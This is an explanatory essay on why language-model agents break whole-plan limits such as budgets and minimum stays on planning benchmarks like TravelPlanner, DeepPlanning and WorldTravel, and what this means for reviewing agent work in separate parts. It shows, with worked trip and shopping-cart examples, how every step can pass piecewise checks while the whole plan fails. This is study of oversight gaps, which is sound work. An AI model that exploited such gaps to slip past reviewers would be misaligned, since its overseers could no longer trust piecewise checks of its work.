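# Why language-model agents break whole-plan limits in multi-step planning, and what this means for oversight by parts

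## What is a global constraint, and how can every step pass while the plan fails?

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, usually by calling tools such as a flight search or a hotel database. Other software runs those tools, keeps their results and decides when to stop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and counts it as part of the agent.

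A plan, such as a week's itinerary or a full shopping cart, is a set of choices, usually in some order, that should together achieve what the user asked an agent for. Research on automated planning uses a stricter definition, under which a plan is valid only if every action is possible when the agent takes it and the final situation satisfies the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) applies this definition to language models. The definition covers a budget only if someone adds it, for instance by making the unspent money part of the situation.

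A local constraint is a requirement that can be judged from one choice alone, such as "the hotel allows pets". A global constraint, such as a budget for the whole trip, can be judged only from several choices together. An aggregate limit is a global constraint on a total across the plan, typically cost or time. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for planning agents make much the same distinction. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) classes the budget as global because it affects the whole itinerary, and classes room type, house rules, cuisine and restaurant ratings as local. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping tasks, describes global requirements as ones that "restrict the entire solution space rather than any single step".

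The term "global constraint" is older than language models and has a slightly different meaning in constraint programming, where a programmer states conditions on variables and a solver searches for values that satisfy them. In *Global Constraints*, van Hoeve and Katriel (2006) define it as a constraint that captures a relation between a non-fixed number of variables, and say that several simpler constraints can typically express the same relation. So a constraint can be global in this sense and still split into small checks. In *To Be or Not to Be... a Global Constraint*, Bessière and Van Hentenryck complained that the field had no formal definition and proposed several. The strictest covers only constraints that no collection of smaller constraints on the same variables can replace, and it comes closest to the difficulty with budgets.

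Oversight by parts means dividing a long piece of AI work and having people, programs or other models judge each part separately. If every part can pass while the whole breaks a limit, then passing them all may be little evidence that the whole is within the limit. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn of this kind of "risk that no single step reveals" in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents.

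### A trip that passes every daily test

Take a three-day trip with a budget of $900. Each day offers a pleasant option at $340 and a plain one at $260, and each price covers everything for that day. A reviewer sees one day at a time and asks whether the chosen option is well rated and costs under $350. Suppose that both options are well rated. Then every day passes, whichever option the agent picks, and there are eight possible trips:

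| Pleasant days | Combinations | Total cost | Within $900? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $780 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | $860 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | $940 | no |
| 3 | 1 | $1,020 | no |

Only 4 of the 8 combinations fit the budget. Three pleasant days pass every daily test but together cost $1,020, which is over budget. It is also hard to attribute the overrun to one day, because replacing any one of them with a plain day lowers the total only to $940, which is still too much.

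The daily test's reliability depends on the slack, which is the difference between the limit and the cost of the cheapest plan that meets every other requirement. Here the cheapest trip costs $780, so the slack is $120. A pleasant day costs $80 more than a plain one, so the slack covers only one pleasant day. With a budget of $1,020, the slack would be $240 and every combination would fit, so a reviewer who checked only single days would never miss an overspend. With a budget of $800, only the plainest trip would fit. The daily test is the same in all three cases. A stricter ceiling of $300 a day would protect the $900 budget, but it would also reject three trips that fit it.

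Whether a trip fits the budget also depends on the agent's habits. If the agent picks the pleasant option at random half the time, half of its trips fit the budget. If it picks that option nine times out of ten, about 3% do, and if it always picks it, none do. The more consistently the agent makes the attractive local choice, the more often the whole trip goes over budget, even though every day passes the daily review.

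### Why compounding is a different failure

Long plans also fail in a more familiar way, because small chances of error accumulate over many steps. If a plan has ten local constraints and the agent meets each with probability 95%, independently of the others, the chance that it meets all ten is 0.95 to the power 10, or about 60%. In general, N independent steps that each succeed with probability p will all succeed with probability p to the power N. Wang and colleagues point out that even at 99% per step, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps.

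Real agents do not follow the formula closely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from it but reports that language models' accuracy changes from step to step, and that models may also correct their own mistakes. Errors can also make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite SWE-agent, a system that lets a model edit program code. Edits by GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that drop may come from harder tasks, a caveat Wang and colleagues apply to this kind of observational evidence in general. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a "useful null model", meaning a baseline to compare with what agents actually do, and that seems right.

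Compounding requires at least one step to be wrong. If the travellers have a dog and the hotel on day two bans pets, day two is wrong whatever the rest of the plan contains, and a careful reader can find the fault by reading that day alone. A plan can break an aggregate limit even when every step is right, so the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Raising the success rate on each of the ten local constraints from 95% to 99% lifts the chance of meeting them all from 60% to about 90%. The same improvement would not fix the trip with three pleasant days, because the agent already passes every daily test.

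The same goes for recovery. Wang and colleagues illustrate its value with a small model, using numbers they chose for the purpose. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of final failure. If the agent never recovers, about 10% of runs avoid final failure through 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of recovering from an error, about 60% do. But recovery depends largely on noticing an error, and in the three pleasant days there is no error to notice until someone adds them up.

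Both failures can occur in one plan, so a broken budget does not prove that every step was sound. Zhang and colleagues describe a type of error in which an agent retrieves the correct price but writes down a different one, such as ¥150 for a room or ticket that costs ¥100. If the agent instead wrote down too low a price, the trip could go over budget without the agent detecting it. That would still be an error in a single step, and a reviewer who compared the entry with the database would catch it.

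### Kinds of global constraint

A budget is the simplest example of a constraint on a sum. Bessière and Van Hentenryck show that such a constraint can't be replaced by smaller constraints on the same variables, although it can be if new variables are added for the partial sums. Suppose the three-day trip has a budget of $950. Any two of the days can be pleasant, because two pleasant days and a plain one cost $940, but three pleasant days cost $1,020. A reviewer could therefore check every pair of days, find no problem, and still approve a trip that is over budget. Sums are harder to handle when the items affect each other's prices. In the shopping tasks of Zhang and colleagues, choosing a more expensive item can make the whole cart cheaper because of a coupon, so picking the cheapest version of each product does not always give the cheapest cart.

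A ban on repetition is easier to divide into smaller checks. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of trip requests, requires that a traveller not visit the same restaurant twice. A dinner at one restaurant and a lunch there two days later are each fine when checked alone, but together they break the rule. Comparing every pair of meals is enough to enforce it, which takes 36 comparisons for a trip with nine meals. Two reviewers who read different days and never exchange notes could still both approve the repeated restaurant.

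Unlike a budget, a minimum stay can make a plan fail for containing too little of something. Xie and colleagues give each place to stay a minimum number of consecutive nights. Suppose a flat requires two nights and the agent books it for Monday, then books a hotel for Tuesday. Monday's booking looks fine by itself, because a second night in the flat could still follow. Tuesday's hotel may be excellent, but booking it leaves the flat with only one night, which breaks the rule.

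Ordering and timing constraints concern how choices fit together. A museum visit until 12:30 and a lunch at 12:15 may each fall within opening hours, but nobody can do both. Zhang and colleagues require schedules to the minute, with no overlaps and feasible journeys between places. In an example outside travel, the checking itself helped cause the failure. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) has a language model plan for two trucks that must move in parallel to their destinations. The model starts with two parallel subtasks, but when the control software reports a breach of the collision rules, the model may respond by sending one truck after the other. The new plan is physically safe, so the software accepts it without further warning, even though the trucks no longer move in parallel. The study counts such plans as failures.

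Shared assumptions are facts that several choices rely on, such as the number of travellers. Zhang and colleagues print a sample itinerary for a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing. It multiplies train fares, meals and tickets by three people, the hotel price by two rooms and taxi fares by one vehicle, for a total of 2,923 yuan. Suppose, as an invented variation, that whoever plans the meals assumes there are only two travellers. The meals then come to 892 yuan instead of 1,338, and the trip to 2,477. Every price per head is correct and so is the addition, but the total is 446 yuan too low because the meals cover only two of the three travellers. This is perhaps the simplest kind of global constraint to turn into a local one, because a reviewer who knows that there are three travellers can spot the fault from the meals alone.

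### How benchmarks count failures

Researchers mostly score planning agents with three rates that come from Xie and colleagues. The rates apply to constraints in groups. One group holds "commonsense" requirements that the user need not spell out, such as not repeating a restaurant, and the other holds "hard" requirements that the user states, such as the budget. In words, the formulas are:

micro pass rate = constraints met, added up over all plans ÷ constraints that apply, added up over all plans

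macro pass rate = plans that meet every constraint of the group ÷ all plans tested

final pass rate = plans that meet every constraint of every group ÷ all plans tested

Two invented plans are each subject to four commonsense constraints and three hard ones. Plan A, the trip with three pleasant days, meets every constraint except the budget, which is a hard one. Plan B meets all three hard constraints, including the budget, but breaks a commonsense constraint by sending the travellers to the same restaurant twice.

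| | Plan A | Plan B | Micro pass rate | Macro pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 7/8 = 87.5% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Hard constraints | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5/6 = 83.3% | 1/2 = 50% |

Neither of the two plans passes, so the final pass rate is 0%, although between them they meet 12 of 14 constraints. The final pass rate is the measure that matters to a traveller, and it remains the primary measure in recent work such as *HiMAP-Travel* (2026). But it ignores how far a plan misses a limit, so a trip that goes one dollar over budget scores the same as one that costs twice the budget.

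Local failures alone can produce a wide gap between the micro rate and the final rate, so the gap does not show that agents cannot handle global constraints. If a plan has ten independent local constraints and no global ones, and an agent meets each constraint 95% of the time, the micro rate is 95% but the macro rate is about 60%. Or suppose Plan A came within budget but put the travellers in a hotel that bans their dog. If "pets allowed" is one of its three hard constraints, every rate above stays the same, but a reviewer checking single days would now catch the fault. Telling local failures from global ones requires the pass rate for each constraint, which Xie and colleagues also report. For a broken budget, it also requires knowing whether any single choice was wrong.

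## What did TravelPlanner test, and what did it find?

The best-known result from TravelPlanner (2024) is that GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, returned a fully valid trip for only 0.6% of requests. Newer systems do far better, and *ATLAS*, a system of several cooperating agents, had raised the score to 44.4% by 2025. Xie and colleagues also concluded that agents struggle with global constraints such as the budget. How well the results support this conclusion depends on details of the benchmark that the overall score doesn't show. These details still matter because later work, such as *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), uses the same scoring rules.

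### The trips, the tools and the budgets

Each task is a request in everyday English. One asks for a five-day trip for seven people from Omaha to two cities in Colorado, with a budget of $35,300 and rooms that allow pets. Xie and colleagues produced 1,225 such requests by picking cities, dates and requirements at random and having GPT-4 put them into words. They kept 1,000 for the final test, 180 for validation during development and 45 as training examples. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. For the longer trips, the request names only a state, and the agent has to choose the cities.

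The requests come in three levels of difficulty. An easy request is for one traveller and states little more than a budget. A medium request is for two to eight people and adds one requirement about cuisine, room type or room rules. A hard request has three such requirements, which can also include a ban on flying or driving.

The agent has six search tools, for cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. They draw on a fixed database of nearly four million records, almost all of them flights. Much of the data is artificial. Xie and colleagues set each flight's price by multiplying its distance by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5. They scattered real restaurants and rooms across cities at random and gave the rooms random house rules. An agent therefore can't rely on what it has learned about real prices and has to read the numbers the tools return.

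TravelPlanner tests agents in two modes. In the two-stage mode, the agent first searches for information and saves what it needs in a notebook, then writes the plan from the notebook alone. It fails if it has not delivered a plan within 30 steps. In the sole-planning mode, TravelPlanner fixes the cities in advance and puts the relevant flights, rooms and restaurants directly into the prompt, so the model only has to choose among them.

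Twenty graduate students wrote a reference plan for every request. A plan counted only if it met every constraint in the scoring program, so each request has at least one solution. The first budgets came from rules of thumb, and Xie and colleagues worried that some were too generous, so they reset each budget using the cost of the human-made plan.

This probably leaves little slack, though the published figures do not show exactly how much. The students had to find a valid plan, not necessarily the cheapest one. If a student's plan costs $1,800, the cheapest valid one might cost $1,750 or $1,350, leaving slack of $50 or $450. Tight budgets test planning well, but they also mean that TravelPlanner's failure rate does not apply to travellers with money to spare.

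### The overall scores

These are the main results on the 1,000 test requests, in percent:

| | Commonsense, micro | Commonsense, macro | Hard, micro | Hard, macro | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, two-stage | 63.3 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, sole-planning | 80.6 | 15.2 | 44.3 | 23.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemini Pro, sole-planning | 64.7 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Greedy search | 72.0 | 0 | 52.4 | 31.8 | 0 |

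With tools, GPT-4-Turbo solved about 0.6% of requests, and the four other models that Xie and colleagues tested solved none. Much of the failure came from not gathering enough information. For a seven-day trip, the reference plans needed four flight searches on average, but GPT-4-Turbo saved only 0.8 flight records. A plan based on so few records must leave out flights or invent them, however well the model budgets. The sole-planning mode removes the need to gather information, so it gives better evidence about planning itself. In that mode, GPT-4-Turbo solved 4.4% of requests.

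Greedy search is a simple program with no language model in it. It takes the first cities that the search returns, chooses the cheapest transport, restaurant and room, and picks attractions at random. None of its plans met all eight commonsense constraints, so its final pass rate was zero. Xie and colleagues do not say which constraints it broke, but it presumably broke the one against repeating restaurants, because it always chooses the cheapest restaurant in town.

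However, greedy search beat GPT-4-Turbo on the hard constraints, meeting all of them in 31.8% of plans against 23.1%. Its score is still lower than one might expect, since greedy search buys the cheapest of everything and the budget is essentially the only hard constraint on the test set's 348 easy requests. It met the hard constraints on only about 318 requests across all levels, so it must have failed at least 30 of the easy ones. Possible reasons are that budgets are tight or that the first cities on the list are expensive to reach.

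### The scores for each constraint

The next table gives the pass rates, in percent, that Xie and colleagues report for GPT-4-Turbo in the sole-planning mode. The second column applies the distinction between local and global constraints by listing how much of the plan someone would have to see to check each constraint.

| Constraint | What a check needs to see | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
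| *Commonsense* | | | | |
| No invented entries | one entry | 76.4 | 71.5 | 79.3 |
| No missing entries | one entry | 94.5 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Activities in that day's city | one day | 89.1 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Sensible route between cities | whole trip | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| No repeated restaurant | whole trip | 91.1 | 89.8 | 87.8 |
| No repeated attraction | whole trip | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| No clashing transport | whole trip | 60.1 | 56.5 | 87.5 |
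| Minimum stay | all nights in one place | 37.4 | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| *Hard* | | | | |
| Budget | whole trip | 37.4 | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| Room rule | one booking | – | 31.5 | 43.6 |
| Room type | one booking | – | 45.7 | 56.7 |
| Cuisine | whole trip | – | 57.5 | 46.7 |
| Ban on flying or driving | one journey | – | – | 77.5 |
| **Final pass rate** | | 8.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Xie and colleagues point to the gap between micro and macro rates, such as 80.6% against 15.2% for the commonsense constraints. They take it as a sign that agents "fail to consider multiple constraints holistically". A simple calculation tests that reading. If the eight commonsense constraints failed independently, the macro rate would be the product of their eight rates. For easy requests that is:

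0.764 × 0.945 × 0.891 × 0.994 × 0.911 × 1.000 × 0.601 × 0.374 ≈ 0.13

The same product is about 8% for medium requests and 14% for hard ones. The average, weighted by the number of test requests at each level, is about 12%. The paper does not report these products, but they can be calculated from its published rates.

GPT-4-Turbo's actual macro rate was 15.2%, slightly higher than independence predicts. If the model had extra difficulty satisfying constraints together, beyond its difficulty with each one, the rate should have been lower. Independent failures are therefore enough to explain the gap. The test is rough because plans for long trips probably break more constraints of every kind than plans for short ones. That would concentrate the failures in fewer plans and raise the macro rate, which could hide a small extra difficulty in satisfying constraints together.

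Most of the gap comes from a few constraints with low pass rates, and the minimum stay has by far the lowest. If its rate were 100% and the others stayed the same, the predicted macro rate would rise from about 12% to about 37%. So an argument that agents fail specifically at global constraints would have to rest on the individual pass rates. The rates for the budget and the minimum stay look low, but they don't differ consistently from the rates for local constraints.

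The model had almost no trouble with some global constraints. It never repeated an attraction, and it avoided repeating a restaurant in 88 to 91% of plans. The restaurant score is more impressive because the sample itinerary in the prompt breaks the rule by listing the same café for breakfast on the second day and lunch on the third.

The model did about as badly on the room rule as on the budget, even though anyone can check a rule such as "no pets" by reading one listing. In medium requests, it respected the room rule 31.5% of the time and the budget 35.1% of the time. Compounding may explain part of the low room-rule score, because a five-day trip covers two cities and so normally needs two bookings. If each booking had a 56% chance of respecting the rule, both would do so only about 31% of the time, but even 56% is low for such a simple check.

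Two of the rows, cuisine and transport, are harder to classify than they look. Oh and colleagues class cuisine as a local constraint, but TravelPlanner's scoring program passes a plan if each requested cuisine appears at some meal during the trip. No single meal can break that rule, so it is global. The transport rule is also global. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) describes it as a ban on driving oneself if the trip also includes a taxi or a flight. GPT-4-Turbo met it in 56.5% of plans for medium requests and 87.5% for hard ones, probably because many hard requests forbid flying or driving. That local instruction removes one of the options that could clash, so the agent may meet the global rule without checking the whole plan.

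### Whether the model knew about the minimum stay

The low scores for minimum stays have a simpler explanation than poor planning. The prompt in the sole-planning mode omits the rule and requires only that all details "align with commonsense", and Xie and colleagues meant to test whether agents apply such constraints without being told to. The accommodation records give a minimum number of nights, but a model that overlooks that field, or doesn't treat it as a constraint on the plan, will fail for a reason that has little to do with looking ahead.

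Telling the model which rules to watch for helps. *Smart Language Agents in Real-World Planning* (2024) reports that GPT-4-Turbo's results improved significantly when the prompt named the constraints it had done poorly on. In *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents*, Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4, given all the information and a hint about the benchmark's unconventional rules, met every commonsense constraint in 45.5% of test plans and passed 14.9% overall.

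Those figures are not directly comparable with the original 15.2% and 4.4%. Zhang, Goh and colleagues used 308 test requests, which matches the number of three-day trips in the test set, each of which involves only one city. The shorter trips may account for much of the improvement. It's still suggestive that the macro rate for hard constraints, which every request already spells out, was only moderately higher, at 29.2% against 23.1%.

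Researchers disagree about whether the minimum stay is a global constraint. Xie and colleagues class it as global, like the budget. Zhang, Goh and colleagues call a constraint local if the results of exactly one subtask can satisfy it, and they give the minimum stay as an example, since the accommodation search can handle it alone. Both classifications are defensible, and the published rate mixes cases of both kinds. Booking a flat with a two-night minimum may become a mistake only when the agent moves the travellers elsewhere on the second night, which is a global failure. But if the minimum is ten nights, the flat is wrong for a three-day trip from the start, and a filter on the listings would remove it.

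### How invented entries affect the budget score

TravelPlanner's scoring program adds up a plan's cost by looking up the price of each flight, meal and room in the database. An entry that is not in the database adds nothing to the total, so an invented hotel would count as free. Without some safeguard, plans with more invented entries would be more likely to come in under budget.

Later papers describe such a safeguard. According to *HiMAP-Travel*, a plan automatically fails the hard constraints if it has missing entries or entries that are not in the database. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) includes the same rule in its instructions for a model that analyses failed plans. The scores of Xie and colleagues fit this account. In the two-stage mode, only 53.4% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans for easy requests had no missing entries. If missing items had counted as free, many of the incomplete plans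 should have passed the budget test, yet only 10.1% of all plans did.

So a failed budget in TravelPlanner does not always mean that the trip cost too much. Xie and colleagues describe a typical slip in the sole-planning mode, where an agent copies the outbound flight number into the return journey. The return flight then doesn't match the database, and the plan fails its budget even if the real total was well within the limit. On a hard request, this one wrong number counts as five failures, because the plan fails the constraint on invented entries, the budget and the three other hard constraints. The final pass rate stays the same, since the invented entry already fails the plan, but the micro and macro rates for hard constraints fall. Multiplying the hard rates together would also be of little use, because one slip makes all the hard constraints fail at once.

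The published rates allow a rough correction. In the sole-planning mode, between 71 and 76% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans for easy requests had no missing or invented entries. The range reflects uncertainty about how often both faults occurred in the same plan. If only those plans could pass the budget test, the 37.4% of all easy-request plans that passed amount to 49 to 53% of them. The corresponding figures are 49 to 52% for medium requests and 32 to 33% for hard ones. GPT-4-Turbo therefore kept to the budget in about half of its complete plans with no invented entries for easy and medium requests, and in about a third for hard requests. These rates are still poor for a model that was given every price, but they are well above the published ones.

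The corrected figures also make it less likely that arithmetic was the main difficulty. Easy requests are for one person and medium requests are for up to eight, so medium requests require multiplying the cost of meals and flights by the number of travellers and booking enough rooms and cars for everyone. If this had been the main difficulty, the rate should have dropped between easy and medium requests, but it hardly changed. It fell on the hard requests, where three other requirements restrict the choice of rooms, restaurants and transport. The budget for a hard request comes from a human plan that also met those requirements, so the money should be sufficient, but probably fewer plans meet both the budget and the requirements.

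### The explanation that Xie and colleagues gave

Xie and colleagues argue that to meet the budget and the minimum stay, an agent must anticipate how a present choice will affect later ones. Language models are autoregressive, so they produce text in order, each piece depending on what came before. On this account, a model picks a hotel for the first night without first exploring several versions of the rest of the week. As remedies, they propose backtracking, in which an agent returns to an earlier choice and changes it, and rules of thumb for looking ahead.

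This conjecture is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it, because none of them changed a model's ability to look ahead or go back while holding everything else constant. Xie later led a separate study that tried to trace planning failures to particular parts of the prompt. Several of the original findings fit the conjecture badly or fit other explanations equally well.

Greedy search is the most awkward case, because it doesn't look ahead or backtrack, yet it met all the hard constraints more often than GPT-4-Turbo did. An agent can often stay within a budget without foresight, just by choosing cheap options. But greedy search could not produce plans that were both cheap and sensible.

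In another test, GPT-4-Turbo used Reflexion, a method that has a model comment on its failed attempts before trying again. The model could also ask for the cost of any single day's plan, but it had to add up the days itself. On the 180 validation requests, the share of plans that met every hard constraint rose from 22.2 to 40.0%, even though the model delivered a plan only 80.6% of the time. The commonsense macro rate fell from 17.2 to 6.1%, and the final pass rate fell from 4.4 to 3.3%, a difference of about two plans. Because the test added both reflection and daily costs, either could explain the improvement on hard constraints. If the daily costs explain it, then part of the original difficulty was keeping track of money already spent, which involves looking back over the plan rather than ahead.

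Xie and colleagues also describe agents that stated the need to minimise costs, then picked items apparently at random, including some expensive ones. These agents recognised the limit but did not act on it, so better foresight might not have helped them.

The repetition rule also leaves an agent more slack than the budget does, which could explain the difference in results without any appeal to how language models write. The database has about 31 restaurants per city on average, and a seven-day trip needs around seven meals in each of its three cities. An agent that picks carelessly but remembers which restaurants it has used will nearly always find a new one. The budget leaves far less room for carelessness because Xie and colleagues set it from a plan that a person had already worked out. The conjecture predicts that a model with no foresight would do well on repetition and badly on the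 budget, but so would any planner that was a little careless with money.

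## Do the models of 2026 still break whole-plan limits?

Models still break whole-plan limits, but in four benchmark studies from 2026, a broken budget is no longer the usual reason the strongest model's trips fail. Three of the studies score complete itineraries, and their best models get between about a third and a half of them fully right. GPT-4-Turbo got 4.4% right on the older TravelPlanner benchmark, even with all the information in its prompt, but the scores are not directly comparable because the newer tests make different and mostly heavier demands. The kinds of failure are more useful to examine than the scores, because someone who saw only a single booking could catch many of the failures.

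### Trips planned to the minute

Zhang and colleagues released DeepPlanning in January 2026, with 120 travel requests, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping requests. For a trip, an agent has nine search tools and must account for every minute of two to seven days, with each activity ending exactly when the next begins. It must also list and add up the costs. Zhang and colleagues started the travel requests from a route and a date, then added wishes, such as a flight after 7:00, and obstacles that an agent discovers only through the tools, such as an attraction closed on the planned day.

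A program checks each trip on eight commonsense dimensions, and a trip passes a dimension only if it passes every check within it. The second column of this table applies the distinction between local and global constraints:

| Dimension | What a check needs to see |
|---|---|
| Every entry exists in the database | one entry |
| Visits and meals fall within opening hours | one entry |
| Visits and meals have a reasonable length | one entry |
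| No overlaps, and enough time for transfers | two neighbouring entries |
| Each day has its meals, sights and hotel | one day |
| The route is connected and returns home | whole trip |
| No repeated restaurants or attractions | whole trip |
| The costs add up correctly | whole trip |

A ninth result records whether the trip meets all of the traveller's own requests, which can include a budget. The composite score is the average of the commonsense score and this ninth result. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning effort, reached a composite score of 85.8 out of 100, but only 35.0% of its trips were fully correct. Claude Opus 4.5 came second, with a composite score of 75.1 and 22.7% of its trips fully correct.

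Zhang and colleagues take the gap between the two measures as a sign that agents struggle to fit correct actions into a coherent whole. The calculation that explained TravelPlanner's gap works here too. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the commonsense dimensions on average and met all of the traveller's requests in 83.3% of trips. If the nine results were independent and the eight dimensions equally hard, the share of fully correct trips would be:

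0.885⁸ × 0.833 ≈ 0.31

If the dimensions differed in difficulty, the product would be even lower. GPT-5.2's actual rate of 35.0% is slightly above this prediction, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 22.7% is about twice its predicted 11%. So the gap does not show that satisfying the requirements together adds difficulty. Failures seem to concentrate in certain trips, probably the long ones, since the composite scores of the three models that Zhang and colleagues examined fell as trips grew from two days to seven. As with TravelPlanner, this clustering could hide a small added difficulty.

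Reasoning made a much larger difference. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and users can switch this off in many current models. The table shows the percentage of fully correct trips and carts with and without it:

| Model | Trips, without | Trips, with | Carts, without | Carts, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4 | 35.0 | 8.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 | 22.7 | 45.8 | 45.0 |
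| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 43.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.0 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 10.6 | 42.5 |

Without reasoning, the best model got fewer than 7% of trips right. Zhang and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently do better, but Claude Opus 4.5 did no better on carts with reasoning than without it. The gains also don't show which kind of failure reasoning removed. GPT-5.2 met all of the traveller's own requests in 29.9% of trips without reasoning and 83.3% with it, but many of those requests concern a single booking, such as a three-star hotel with a washing machine.

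### Errors in 140 failed runs

Zhang and colleagues labelled the errors in 140 failed runs of Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, 80 of them trips and 60 of them carts. The largest category was what they call global optimisation failures, with 101 in the trips and 52 in the carts. A single run can contain more than one such error, so the trips have more errors than runs. Since the 60 carts had only 52, at least eight of them failed without any global error.

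The category also includes much more than broken budgets, such as overlapping activities, gaps in the logic between one day and the next, repeated types of restaurant and failures to find the cheapest combination of items and coupons. We therefore can't tell from the total of 101 how many trips cost too much. Some of these errors are global only in a weak sense. An overlap, for example, can be spotted by reading two neighbouring entries.

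Local errors were common too. In the trips, Zhang and colleagues counted 86 cases where the agent overlooked an unstated local constraint, for instance by trying to book four seats on a flight with two left. A reviewer who knew the party's size would catch that error from that booking alone.

A later study, *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026), found similar results for a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. With reasoning and a plain harness, the model got 25.0% of DeepPlanning's trips and 50.8% of its carts fully right. On 60 of the travel tasks, its most frequent faults concerned the feasibility of the schedule and the structure of the days. In shopping, its most frequent fault was a product that lacked a feature the user had asked for, which occurred in 24.2% of 60 tasks. This is a local error, although Zhang and colleagues designed the shopping test around the whole cart.

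### Timetables without a budget

*WorldTravel* isolates the problem of time. In this benchmark from February 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set 150 tasks in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence, with more than 15 constraints per task on average. The hard constraints, which decide whether an itinerary counts as feasible, all concern time. An activity must start at a bookable slot, fall within opening hours and last long enough. It must also leave time to reach the next one:

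start of next activity ≥ end of current activity + travel time + arrival buffer

Suppose a museum visit ends at 12:30, the restaurant is 15 minutes away and guests should arrive 10 minutes early. Lunch can't start before 12:55. If the restaurant offers tables only at 12:30 and 14:00, lunch moves to 14:00, and the guests may then miss a guided tour at 15:00. An earlier museum slot might solve the problem, but the agent has to detect the conflict before it commits to the later slot.

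GPT-5.2 produced a feasible itinerary for 32.67% of the tasks when the tools returned text, and for 19.33% when they returned screenshots of web pages. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 21.33% and 14.00%. Five people with graduate-level education reached 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks, so the tasks are hard, but people can do most of them.

None of the benchmark's hard constraints is an aggregate limit, such as a budget for the trip. Once the agent has written down a start and end time for everything, a reviewer can check each rule by looking at one activity or two neighbouring ones. Costs appear only in a softer requirement, which tests whether the agent chose the right tickets and stated the right price. The benchmark scores this requirement only for feasible itineraries. The low scores therefore don't show that models overspend or that their failures escape local checks.

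A constraint that is easy to check can still be hard to satisfy, because the only valid slot may depend on choices made for the rest of the day. But some of the errors look simpler. In one example, an exhibition offered tours at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00, and the model scheduled the visit in the morning. In another, the user wanted an in-depth visit of four to five hours, and the model scheduled two. Across the ten models with text input, rules about entry slots and opening hours, which a reviewer could check from a single activity, had an average satisfaction rate of 27%, against 40% for the rule about getting from one activity to the next.

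Two further tests narrow down the cause. Wang, Yang and colleagues took the 30 tasks with the most fixed appointments and gave the models a structured list of every relevant opening hour, slot, duration and travel time. GPT-5.2 solved 11 tasks with the list and 11 without it, so a lack of information does not explain its failures there. In the other test, they told models to ignore prices and hotel preferences and concentrate on the timetable. GPT-5.2 solved only one more task out of 150, although Doubao 1.8 Pro, a ByteDance model, improved from 8.67% to 18.00%.

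The results by number of constraints offer some evidence that compounding alone does not explain the failures. The average share of feasible itineraries was 36.3% for tasks with six or seven hard constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, and 3.4% with ten or eleven. A model that met each constraint independently about 86% of the time would get about 36% of the smallest tasks right and about 19% of those with ten or eleven constraints, far more than the observed 3.4%. Wang, Yang and colleagues infer a limit on planning capacity at around ten constraints.

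Constraints may interfere with each other as they accumulate, as one would expect in a tightly coupled timetable. But the larger tasks may also contain harder constraints, and the test did not add constraints to otherwise identical tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 36.67% of the 30 tasks with the most fixed appointments, slightly more than its 32.67% on the whole benchmark. If coupling were the main difficulty, and fixed appointments measured it well, GPT-5.2 should have done worst on these tasks.

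### Shopping carts and coupons

In the shopping half of DeepPlanning, the limits on money depend on several choices together. An agent must find products that fit the user's requirements and combine them with coupons to reach the lowest total price. Cross-store coupons apply to the whole cart, and same-brand coupons only to items from one brand. Some coupons can be used together if the relevant subtotal still reaches each coupon's threshold after earlier discounts.

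Here is an invented case that uses one of the coupons in the benchmark's instructions, which takes 200 yuan off a cart of at least 1,200 yuan. The user needs shoes and a jacket, has a budget of 1,100 yuan and owns one such coupon. The only suitable shoes cost 700 yuan, and two jackets are suitable:

| Jacket | Price of both items | Discount | Final price | Within 1,100 yuan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
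| 450 yuan | 1,150 | 0 | 1,150 | no |
| 520 yuan | 1,220 | 200 | 1,020 | yes |

Choosing the jacket that costs 70 yuan more makes the whole cart 130 yuan cheaper. A reviewer who looked at the jacket alone and preferred the lower price would reject the only cart that fits the budget. A stricter daily price ceiling could at least guarantee the total in the three-day trip with a $900 budget, but a stricter ceiling on the jacket would rule out that cart.

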